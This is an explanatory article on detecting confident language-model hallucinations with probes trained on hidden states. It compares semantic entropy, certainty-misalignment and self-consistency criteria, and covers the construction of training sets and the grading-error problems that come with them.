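# Probes trained on the errors a language model makes with high certainty

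## Background: certain errors, sampling scores and probes

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position. Sometimes it gives a factually wrong answer to a question that has a known correct answer, which is one common meaning of *hallucination*. Many methods for detecting hallucinations ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. These methods miss *certain errors*, which are wrong answers that the model gives with high certainty. Some researchers therefore train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally while processing an answer, and choose or weight the training examples to emphasize certain errors.

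### Semantic entropy and its blind spot

A model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, what the protein STARD10 does. STARD10 transfers lipids, but one answer was that it inhibits the mTOR signalling pathway, another that it shapes the cell's internal skeleton, and a third that it regulates meiosis. These answers look like guesses. If a model were asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answered "Sydney" every time, it would also be wrong, but its answers would not look like guesses.

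Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues propose, puts a number on the difference. They sample ten answers and group them by meaning: two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. Another language model judges the entailment. They then compute the entropy over the groups,

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. In the standard version P(c) is the summed probability of the sampled answers in the group, rescaled so that all groups add up to 1. There is also a "discrete" version for models that do not expose their probabilities. It sets P(c) to the share of samples that fall in the group, and it performs about as well. The table applies it, with natural logarithms, to three questions. The tallies are made up for illustration, though the question about fado comes from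 Farquhar and colleagues, whose model did keep answering "Portugal".

| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Correct? | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does STARD10 do? | Six meanings, with 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 answers | No | 1.70 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | "Sydney", 10 answers | No | 0 |
| Which European country has fado as its national music? | "Portugal", 10 answers | Yes | 0 |

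For STARD10, the entropy is −(0.3 ln 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1), or 1.70. "Sydney" and "Portugal" each have a single group with P(c) = 1, so their entropy is zero, since log 1 = 0. The standard version also gives zero, because rescaling gives the only group a probability of 1 whatever the token probabilities of its answers were.

A cleverer formula would not help. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, point out that the existing scores of this kind are all functions of one matrix, whose entries record how strongly each sampled answer entails each other one. Semantic entropy is one such function. The average distance between pairs of answers is another, and there are several based on the matrix's eigenvalues. Ten answers of "Sydney" produce a matrix filled with ones, and so do ten answers of "Portugal". A function returns the same output for the same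 input, so every one of these scores treats the two cases alike. (With longer answers the entailment model will return values a little below 1 that shift with the wording, but there is no reason to expect those shifts to follow the truth.)

Xue and colleagues also trained a neural network to find the best possible function of the matrix, and the best existing scores already performed nearly as well on two question-answering datasets. Further progress therefore has to come from information that the samples do not contain. Xue and colleagues get this information by comparing the model's answers with answers sampled from another model. The other obvious source is the model's internals.

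Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for errors that change with the random seed, which they call confabulations. They say it does not suit some other mistakes, including "consistent errors learned from the training data". The meaning of "confabulation" varies between papers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for nearly the opposite, an error that recurs however one phrases the question. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) use the clearer terms "transient" and "stubborn" hallucinations.

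In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted *self-consistent errors* in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They defined these as wrong answers where 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning, though other researchers use different cutoffs. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. These were open models from 2024, and the trend may not extend to today's strongest systems. If it does, certain errors make up a growing share of the mistakes that remain, and sampling scores become less useful as models improve.

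### Hidden states, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at a single position. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds an update to it, so that, in the account given by *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

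new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

A *hidden state* is the vector for one token at one layer, and the *residual stream* is the running sum passed from layer to layer. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. LLaMA 2 7B, for example, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A five-token answer therefore involves 160 hidden states, and a typical probe reads only one.

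There is a general reason to expect more information in a model's hidden states than in its answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, ranks the places where one can measure a model's uncertainty: first the updates that each layer writes, then hidden states, token probabilities and the meanings of the answers. Each follows from the one before by a fixed computation, so information can be lost but not added. In the survey's example, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, is given a maths question. Its sampled answers agree on a wrong result, yet the hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This single example shows that the pattern can occur, but not how often. The ranking is also limited because a hidden state may hold more information than the output without holding any more about whether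 the answer is true.

### A linear probe

The simplest way to find out what a hidden state holds is to fit a linear classifier to it. Write h for the hidden state, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a single number. The probe's output is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid then maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1, which is p, the probability that the answer is wrong. Many papers have the probe predict correctness instead, which only flips the signs of w and b. For a toy hidden state h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.8, 0.5, −1.2) and b = −1, the product w·h is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5. Adding b gives −0.5, so p ≈ 0.38. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction an answer's hidden state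 lies.

The weights come from labelled answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, describe the usual recipe. They put questions with known answers to a model, compare each response with the reference answer, label it correct or wrong, and discard refusals. Next they record a hidden state for each response and fit the probe to predict the label. With y = 1 for a wrong answer and y = 0 for a correct one, fitting means choosing w and b to make the cross-entropy loss

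−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible on average over the training answers. If the toy answer above is in fact wrong, its loss is −ln 0.38, about 0.97. A training step then shifts w by a small multiple of (y − p)h, which moves it towards the hidden states of errors that the probe scored too low and away from those of correct answers that it scored too high. The language model itself does not change. For LLaMA 2 7B the whole probe is 4,097 numbers, and using it costs almost nothing once the model has produced the answer, whereas semantic entropy needs ten extra generations. Some researchers replace the linear formula with a small neural network, but the training works in the same way.

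A probe can fit its training answers and still be useless on new ones, so researchers use one held-out set of questions to choose which layer to probe and report results on another.

### AUROC

The standard measure of such detectors is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

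Suppose a probe assigns scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to three errors, and 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to four correct answers. Pairing each error with each correct answer gives 12 pairs. The error at 0.9 outranks all four correct answers, the one at 0.6 outranks three, and the one at 0.3 outranks two. Nine of the 12 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Suppose semantic entropy is used to separate three certain errors, all with entropy 0, from four correct answers. Three of the correct answers also have entropy 0, and the fourth has 0.33 because one of its ten samples differed from the rest. Each error ties with three correct answers and loses to the fourth, which gives 1.5 out of 4, or 0.375. This is worse than guessing, because the score ranks the fourth correct answer as the most likely error. Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored close to 0.5 or below it on self-consistent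 errors. Part of that result follows from the definition, because an error counts as self-consistent only if its samples agree.

A good overall AUROC can hide this failure. Suppose a fifth of all errors are certain, and a detector's AUROC is 0.45 on those and 0.90 on the rest, measured against the same correct answers. Its AUROC over all errors is then 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.81, so detectors need a separate test on certain errors.

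### Where probes for correctness came from

The current line of work dates largely from 2023, and its early experiments used models that are now far out of date. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote and collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They fed the statements to two models, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA 2 7B, and trained a small neural network on the hidden states. Each time, they trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. At the best of the five layers they tried, average accuracy was 71 percent for OPT and 83 percent for LLaMA 2, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

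Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT assigned the sentence "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because the false sentence is short and common in text. Their probe gave the false sentence a 3 percent chance of being true and the true one 62 percent. A probe can thus classify a statement as false even when the model rates it as highly probable text. But most of their statements came from tables of facts, which OPT only had to read. On 245 sentences that OPT had generated itself, the probe's accuracy fell to 64 percent at best, or 71 percent after Azaria and Mitchell tuned the cut-off on some of those sentences.

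The word "lying" in their title suggests a model that holds the truth internally and outputs something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this idea on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using linear probes and three datasets of questions and claims. In their opening example, "Is Sting a police officer?", a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 while the probe favours "no". The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers on all three datasets, by less than a percentage point on one and by 20 points on another. But most disagreements occurred when either the probe or the model was unsure, and much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. A detector of errors made with high certainty has to catch cases where the model is confidently wrong, and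 cases where the probe was also confidently right were rare on two of the three datasets.

More recent evidence is more favorable to probes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models to each of about 1,700 factual questions, then tested how well different scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones. A linear probe beat every score based on the models' outputs, including the probability of "True" when the model was asked to check an answer. The average relative gap was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never gave it in the 1,000 samples. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called B58. The probe gave "BMW"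 a 0.02 chance of being correct and ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

Ranking candidate answers to one question differs from flagging a single answer among thousands of unrelated ones, and the evidence that probes can do the second is mixed. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise types of error, errors that a model repeated in at least half of 30 samples were much harder to identify than errors scattered over many answers. Semantic entropy outperformed the linear probe that Farquhar and colleagues used as a baseline, over errors of all kinds. Liew and colleagues argue that methods which analyse a fixed hidden state fail altogether on stubborn errors. However, the methods they name, EigenScore and Effective Rank, measure the geometry of hidden states and do not learn from labelled answers, so their argument does not show that trained probes also fail.

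None of these probes were trained on errors that researchers had selected for certainty, which may matter a good deal. When many of the training errors are hesitant, a probe can do well by detecting hesitation, which sampling would have revealed anyway. Gekhman and colleagues raise a similar worry about earlier work, that a classifier may separate true from false by reading the model's uncertainty, with no knowledge of the fact involved. This shortcut no longer works if the hesitant errors are removed from the training set. If hidden states carry more information than the output does, a probe trained on certain errors might then catch errors that sampling misses. It can do so only if "Sydney" and "Portugal" leave different traces inside the model, and a model that has thoroughly absorbed a falsehood may process it just as it processes a fact.

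## Choosing which errors count as certain

Published rules for choosing which errors count as certain select quite different answers. One requires that the model is certain of a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly under a plain prompt. Another requires that repeated samples all give wrong answers with the same meaning, and a looser one requires only that every sample is wrong. A probe trained on errors on questions the model can usually answer may learn something different from a probe trained on falsehoods the model has absorbed.

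### Certainty misalignment

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model can otherwise answer the question correctly and by how certain it is of its wrong answer. It calls an error *certainty misalignment* (CM) when the model can answer correctly but is certain of its wrong answer. An earlier paper by the same group, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), calls such errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

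An error has to pass three checks to count as CM. First, to test its knowledge, the model answers the question six times, once greedily (taking the most probable token at every step) and five times with random sampling, and all six answers must match the reference answer. Next, the model gets the same question after a harmless preamble, such as "Would you mind helping me with a question that's a bit tricky?", and its greedy answer must be wrong. An error that passes these two checks is a *known-answer error*. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after a preamble telling it to be truthful and accurate. Finally, the model's certainty in the wrong answer must exceed a threshold.

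Simhi and colleagues measure certainty in three ways. The simplest is the probability of the answer's first token, skipping openers such as "The answer is". A variant subtracts the probability of the runner-up, so a token at 0.50 whose nearest rival has 0.45 scores only 0.05. They also use semantic entropy over ten samples, where low values mean high certainty. (Their formula averages −log P(c) over the groups without weighting by P(c), but a single group still scores 0.)

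To set the threshold, they compare the errors with correct answers to other questions that the model knows. For any candidate threshold t, they count the errors above it and the correct answers below it. The threshold they use, T*, makes the total as small as possible:

T* = the t that minimises [number of errors with certainty > t] + [number of correct answers with certainty < t]

Take five errors with certainties of 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90, and five correct answers with 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95.

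| Threshold t | Errors above t | Correct answers below t | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Any threshold between 0.60 and 0.70 gives the minimum of 2. Only the error at 0.90 is above it, so one error in five counts as certain.

The example has as many errors as correct answers, and Simhi and colleagues balance their data in the same way. In practice, known-answer errors are much rarer than correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the CHOKE paper lists about 27 correct answers for every known-answer error. Suppose each correct answer in the example stood for ten. A threshold of 0.65 would then misclassify 1 + 10 = 11 answers, while 0.38 would still misclassify 3. T* would fall below 0.40, and three of the five errors would count as certain. Balancing therefore makes the threshold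 stricter and lowers the reported number of certain errors, which is why Simhi and colleagues balance their data.

"Certain" is a relative term here. In one of the CHOKE experiments, T* for Mistral 7B was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about 20 percent of known-answer errors exceeded it. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which was trained further to follow instructions, about 20 percent of errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Simhi and colleagues give one example of a certain error with a first-token probability of only 0.31, although its semantic entropy is zero. Even the best threshold will normally leave a few errors above it, because no certainty measure separates errors from correct answers perfectly. The number of these errors, and whether the same questions keep producing them, matter more than the fact that some exist.

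### Agreement between samples

Tan and colleagues count a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error only if all 15 further samples have the same meaning as that answer. Their rule does not check whether the model knows the correct answer, and it uses no fitted threshold.

The sampling temperature implicitly affects how strongly a model must favor a wrong answer for it to count as certain under this rule. At temperature T, each token's probability becomes proportional to its original value raised to the power 1/T, so the temperature of 0.5 that Tan and colleagues use squares the probabilities and then rescales them. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.75 and "Canberra" 0.25, each as a single token. Squaring gives 0.5625 and 0.0625, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. The chance that all 15 samples are "Sydney" is then 0.9^15, or about 21 percent, compared with 0.75^15, or about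 1 percent, at temperature 1.

*H-Neurons* (2025) uses a looser requirement. To find individual neurons associated with hallucination, Gao, Chen and colleagues needed examples that did not depend on a single random sample. They drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and kept the questions where all ten were wrong and none was a refusal. They call this "consistency filtering", but the wrong answers don't have to agree with each other, so the made-up answers about STARD10, which had six different meanings, would pass.

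The next table applies all three rules to the question of Australia's capital, using invented probabilities. CM uses first-token probability with T* = 0.65, and the greedy answer after the harmless preamble is "Sydney" in every row.

| Answers after the preamble | Six answers to the plain prompt | CM? | Self-consistent? | Ten out of ten wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" 0.99, "Canberra" 0.01 | All "Canberra" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
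| "Sydney" 0.75, "Canberra" 0.25 | All "Canberra" | Yes | Probably not (21% chance) | Probably not (6% chance) |
| "Sydney" 0.99, "Melbourne" 0.01 | All "Sydney" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Sydney" 0.40, "Melbourne" 0.35, "Perth" 0.25 | A mix of wrong cities | No | No | Yes |

The rules agree only when the model can name Canberra and still gives "Sydney" almost all the probability. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.75, the error counts as CM, but a quarter of the samples at temperature 1 would be "Canberra", so a sampling score might catch it. A model that spreads its guesses over three wrong cities passes Gao and colleagues' test, although semantic entropy would flag it. Tan and colleagues' rule is the best fit for a detector meant to catch what sampling scores miss, because it selects exactly the errors on which the samples agree. The CM rule is more useful for studying why a model errs when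 it can produce the right answer.

### What the knowledge check leaves out

Suppose a model has learned, wrongly, that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer under every prompt. It fails the knowledge check, so the error cannot count as CM, however certain the model is. Simhi and colleagues exclude such cases on purpose, because they wanted to show that high-certainty errors are not simply the result of missing or false information. The CHOKE paper leaves errors that the model seems to hold as true to future work. *HACK* puts them under "uninformed guess", a category that also covers confident fabrication.

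Counting only errors on questions the model knows excludes most errors. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 15,829 questions correctly in all six attempts and 7,356 in none. The natural-sounding preambles made it err on about 5 percent of the questions it knew, or roughly 820. Known-answer errors were thus about a tenth of the total. The same calculation gives about a twentieth on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Only a fraction of known-answer errors are CM.

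A model can fail the knowledge check on a question and still encode the correct answer, as Gekhman and colleagues' Volvo example shows. Simhi and colleagues tested their division with *steering*, which adds a vector to the model's activations to move them from the average for errors towards the average for correct answers. Steering can only bring out an answer that the model already encodes in some form. On TriviaQA it corrected 13 to 21 percent of known-answer errors, but only 5 to 7 percent of errors on questions that had failed the knowledge check. This supports the division, but the difference could also arise because known-answer errors come from questions where a change of preamble has already flipped the answer, so other disturbances may flip it back quite easily.

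*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies the excluded group most directly. It defines a delusion as an error whose certainty exceeds the model's average certainty on correct answers. In the ten-answer example above, that average is 0.74, so again only the error at 0.90 qualifies. The paper does not check whether the model knows the correct answer, so its delusions include known-answer errors as well as apparent false beliefs.

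When a prompt invited models to refuse questions they could not answer, they refused less often on questions that had produced delusions than on those that had produced ordinary errors. Delusions were also more likely to persist after Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models to reject questions they had got wrong, and models tended to repeat them when asked to reconsider. Some of this follows from defining delusions as wrong answers to which a model gives very high probability, since that leaves little probability for a refusal or a correction. The persistence after fine-tuning is more informative, because fine-tuning could have changed those probabilities.

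In experiments with synthetic training data, Xu and colleagues found that delusions became more common when more of the data was wrong, and when the wrong statements agreed with each other. Tan and colleagues also suggest that widespread misconceptions in training data may cause such errors. If these were the main cause, different models should share many of their self-consistent errors, because developers train them on much of the same web text. But Llama3.1-70B made a self-consistent error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. This is weak evidence against a large role for shared misconceptions, because the Llama model is five times larger and presumably knows more of the answers, which would reduce the overlap whatever the cause.

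### How common certain errors are

Simhi and colleagues found that CM made up between 9 and 43 percent of known-answer errors, depending on the model, dataset and certainty measure. For the base version of Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the figures were 40 percent by first-token probability and 20 percent by semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, the figures were 18 and 11 percent. Combining the first-token figures with the rates of known-answer errors implies that CM occurred on roughly 1 percent of all the questions the model knows in TriviaQA and 4 percent in Natural Questions.

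The choice of certainty measure matters even more in the data of Xu and colleagues. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, between 21 and 78 percent of errors counted as delusions, depending on the measure. The rates were highest when the model was asked to state its own confidence. For an older version of Mistral 7B, this method put 92 percent of errors above the threshold, which is the average certainty of correct answers. The model probably gave nearly every answer the same high number. If most answers get 100 and a few get less, the average for correct answers is slightly below 100 and almost every error exceeds it. Stated confidence is therefore a poor way to select training examples, at least for models like these. Three other measures were token probability, agreement between samples, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked to check its answer. With certainty converted to ranks,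 each of these alone gave Qwen2.5-7B a delusion rate between 19 and 32 percent, and combining them was more selective, with a rate of 13 percent.

Tan and colleagues found on both TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, that self-consistent errors do not become rarer in larger models. A larger model may still correct some errors that a smaller one makes with certainty, while becoming certain of other wrong answers that the smaller one was unsure of. Simhi and colleagues also found that Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its known-answer errors as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so.

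Xu and colleagues' results on TriviaQA allow a partial check of the trend. Each cell gives delusions as a percentage of errors, then as a percentage of all answers.

| Model | Certainty measured by agreement between samples | Certainty measured by token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 / 12.8 | 20.8 / 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.9 / 10.4 | 23.4 / 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 / 5.8 | 25.5 / 7.3 |
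| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.2 / 9.2 | 32.2 / 5.6 |

In every comparison, delusions make up a larger share of the bigger model's errors. Their share of all answers rises only for Llama, and only when agreement between samples is the measure. The pattern is less regular on Natural Questions, where the share by agreement was 22 percent for the larger Qwen model and 32 percent for the smaller one. The threshold also varies with each model's average certainty, so these figures do not measure quite the same thing as the counts by Tan and colleagues. It seems likely that high-certainty errors become a larger share of errors as models improve, but it is less clear whether they become more common overall.

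### Whether the same errors recur

If a few errors exceed T* only by chance, a probe has no stable group to learn. Simhi and colleagues therefore tested whether the same questions produce high-certainty errors under different preambles. They measured the overlap between two sets of questions with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. They compared this overlap with the overlap between random subsets of the same size drawn from the known-answer errors.

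Suppose each of two preambles causes 100 errors, 60 questions are answered wrongly under both, and 20 errors under each preamble are certain. If the certain errors were chosen at random, each shared question would have a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of being certain under both preambles. The two sets of 20 would then share about 2.4 questions, for a Jaccard similarity of roughly 2.4 / 37.6, or 6 percent. If they actually share 10 questions, the similarity is 10 / 30, or 33 percent. The permutation test repeats the random selection 10,000 times and counts how often it produces at least as much overlap as the real sets have.

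The actual results resemble this example. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the overlap between CM errors was 26 to 41 percent across six models, compared with 5 to 14 percent for random subsets. With semantic entropy, it was 13 to 27 percent, compared with 4 to 10 percent. All the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.008), and TriviaQA gave similar results. The gap remained when Simhi and colleagues looked only at questions that the model got wrong with each of two preambles, so error-prone questions alone do not explain it.

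This is good evidence that CM is not random noise. In the abstract of the published CHOKE paper, Simhi and colleagues go further and call these errors "fundamentally distinct from other hallucinations". The overlap test does not establish that, because the least certain errors also recur more often than random subsets do. For the base version of Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the overlap between two preambles was 28 percent for the most certain errors, 23 percent for an equal number of the least certain ones, and 5 percent for random subsets. The gap between the most and least certain errors was only 3 to 10 percentage points across the three base models, and 9 to 22 points in the instruction-tuned models. Most of the effect in base models may therefore arise because a model's certainty about a question changes little from one preamble to another. For a probe to work, certain errors must also differ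 from correct answers in some other way. Simhi and colleagues did find that the first token of a CM answer is shorter on average than that of an uncertain error, but they have no explanation, and the difference may have little to do with truth.

Mislabelled answers are another possible source of overlap. Simhi and colleagues give six examples of CM errors in the CHOKE paper, and two of them look like correct answers. Gemma answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area. That is the standard term in ecology, but the expected answer was "biodiversity". The instruction-tuned Gemma said Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*. She did in the 2018 remake, but the expected answer was June Lockhart, who had the role in the original series.

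Selecting for certainty makes this problem worse, because models tend to be more certain when they are right. Suppose 1 in 40 answers labelled as errors is correct, and that 80 percent of correct answers exceed the certainty threshold but only 20 percent of real errors do. Out of 1,000 labelled errors, 20 of the 25 mislabelled answers and 195 of the 975 real errors would pass. The share of bad labels would rise from 2.5 percent to about 9 percent. The permutation test cannot detect these bad labels, since a model can repeat a correct answer under different preambles just as easily as a wrong one. A training set of certain errors therefore needs more careful labelling than an ordinary probe's training set.

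## Building the training set

Language models rarely make errors with high certainty, so a researcher who wants to train a probe on these errors has to ask a model thousands of questions and discard almost all the answers. The resulting training set is small, and a large part of it can be correct answers that a grader marked wrong.

### Collecting known-answer errors

Simhi and colleagues start with 70,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They keep only questions whose reference answer is at most five tokens long, because a program can grade short answers by looking for an exact match. They also drop questions from Natural Questions that have no reference answer or more than one.

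Simhi and colleagues next run the six-answer knowledge test, with three solved examples in the prompt. They set aside the 3 to 5 percent of questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time, along with those it never gets right, and sample up to 20,000 of those it answers correctly all six times.

They then ask each of these known questions again after a preamble. There are 56 preambles in seven settings. Four settings are requests for help, from "Please help me with the next questions!" to a longer message about a school project. The fifth is a story in which Alice puts test questions to Bob, a weaker student who only needs to pass. The sixth is an instruction to be clear, concise and factually accurate, and for the seventh they pick at random from 50 paraphrases of that instruction. They count an answer as an apparent error if the reference answer does not appear in its first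 ten tokens.

Some apparent errors, especially from instruction-tuned models, are correct answers in different words. The pipeline therefore uses five general filters, which remove an apparent error if it begins with "The answer is not", contains a synonym of the reference answer, shares more than half its word stems with the reference answer, differs from it by at most two letters, or consists only of the reference answer's first word. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, which usually puts its final answer in bold, a sixth filter removes errors without bold markers.

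Together the filters removed between 10 and 45 percent of the apparent errors. Some of those removed were probably real errors. For example, the filters would delete a confusion of "Iran" with "Iraq" because the names differ by one letter. Simhi and colleagues call their criterion "very harsh" and defend it by saying they wanted to prove that high-certainty errors exist. Such a strict criterion is less clearly justified for a training set, where examples are scarce and confusions between similar names may be worth learning from.

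The last step is to score the certainty of each remaining error and keep those above T*.

### Matched sets of self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues ask each question plainly, without a knowledge test or preambles, take the greedy answer, and have Llama-3.1-70B compare it with the reference. The grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and they discard those not attempted. They do not need filters for wording because a language model can match "sasha and malia obama" to "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama". They then draw 15 more samples for each wrong answer to check whether it is self-consistent.

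They build two training sets from these answers. In one, all the errors are self-consistent, and in the other, none are. Both sets have the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers, so if a probe does worse on self-consistent errors, a shortage of training data cannot be the reason.

### How many errors remain

The percentages Simhi and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of what their pipeline yields for the base Mistral 7B model on TriviaQA.

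| Step | Answers left |
|---|---|
| Questions that the model answers correctly six times out of six | 20,000 |
| Apparent errors after a preamble (about 5 percent) | 1,000 |
| Errors left after the filters (which remove 10 to 45 percent) | 550–900 |
| Errors above T* by first-token probability (about 18 percent) | 100–160 |

The actual counts fit this estimate. In the CHOKE paper, Simhi and colleagues list 691 known-answer errors for this model after the school-project preamble and 809 after the story about Alice and Bob. At 18 percent, about 124 and 146 of these are certain errors. Splitting them evenly between training and test sets, as in *HACK*, leaves 60 to 75 for training in each case.

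Mistral 7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. When there are fewer training examples than dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect training accuracy on 70 high-certainty errors and 70 correct answers would therefore be no evidence that the probe had found a real difference between them.

Pooling errors from different preambles gives more examples, but many questions recur. The certain errors after the two preambles above have a Jaccard similarity of 28 percent, so the 270 errors come from about 270 / 1.28 ≈ 210 different questions. All answers to one question then have to go on the same side of the split, so that the probe isn't tested on questions it was trained on. A different dataset or model can help more. On Natural Questions, the same model made 1,732 known-answer errors after the school-project preamble,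 and about 40 percent of errors there are certain, which gives nearly 700 certain errors. The instruction-tuned Mistral yields about 300 certain errors on TriviaQA, but Gemma-2-9B made only 375 known-answer errors there after the school-project preamble, before any selection for certainty.

### Grading mistakes

Wrong labels do more harm in a small training set, and selecting for certainty raises their share. Models are usually certain when they are right, so correct answers mislabeled as errors tend to pass the selection. The table shows how strong the effect can be for a made-up model that answers 10,000 questions, with a grader that marks 1 percent of the correct answers as wrong.

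| | Correct answers | Real errors | Correct answers marked wrong | Share of labelled errors that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 6,500 | 200 | 65 | 65 / 265 = 25% |
| Hesitant | 1,500 | 1,800 | 15 | 15 / 1,815 = 0.8% |

Only 80 of the 2,080 labelled errors, or about 4 percent, are mislabelled. A spot check of the whole set would look reassuring, even though a quarter of the answers labelled as high-certainty errors would be correct.

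During training, each of these answers pulls the probe's weights towards the hidden states of correct answers. During testing, they limit the score any probe can reach. Even a perfect detector would rank the 65 mislabelled answers above other correct answers only about half the time, so its AUROC on the certain errors would be about 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.88. Its AUROC on the hesitant errors would be almost 1, so label noise alone can make the certain errors look harder to detect than they are.

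The problem should get worse as models improve, because a better model gives more correct answers that a grader can mislabel and makes fewer real errors. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, contains an extreme case, with a person in place of the model. After two human trainers had agreed on the reference answers, a third answered 1,000 of the questions, and a ChatGPT grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Of those 56, 15 were right, 28 revealed problems with the dataset, and 13 were mistakes by the third trainer. The grader had wrongly rejected less than 2 percent of the right answers, but about three quarters of the apparent errors were faults in the grading or the data.

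Both groups checked their grading by hand. Simhi and colleagues looked at 40 answers that exact matching had classified as errors and found one that was essentially correct. Tan and colleagues found that 1 of 300 grades disagreed with human annotation. The samples are small, so the 95 percent confidence intervals reach up to about 13 percent for the first check and 1.8 percent for the second. Neither group separately checked the grading of certain errors, where mistakes matter most. If a grader wrongly rejected 1 in 300 correct answers in the example above, 22 correct answers would end up among the 200 certain errors, and 10 percent of the resulting set would be mislabelled.

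### Wrong reference answers

A grader can also mark a correct answer wrong because the reference answer is wrong. Suppose a dataset lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a model always answers "Canberra". In Simhi and colleagues' pipeline, none of the model's six answers match the reference, so the question fails the knowledge test and is excluded. Under Tan and colleagues' rule, the model has given the same "wrong" answer 16 times, so "Canberra" enters the training set as a self-consistent error. Their manual check would not reveal the mistake if the annotators relied on the same reference answers as the grader.

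The knowledge test protects less well against questions with several right answers. A model can give the listed answer six times and another right answer after the preamble, as happened with the two actresses who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* (2021) found that Natural Questions items with several reference answers are often ambiguous, whereas in TriviaQA the reference answers are usually different wordings of the same answer. Simhi and colleagues probably remove many ambiguous questions by dropping Natural Questions items with several reference answers, but ambiguous questions with only one listed answer, like the one about *Lost in Space*, stay in.

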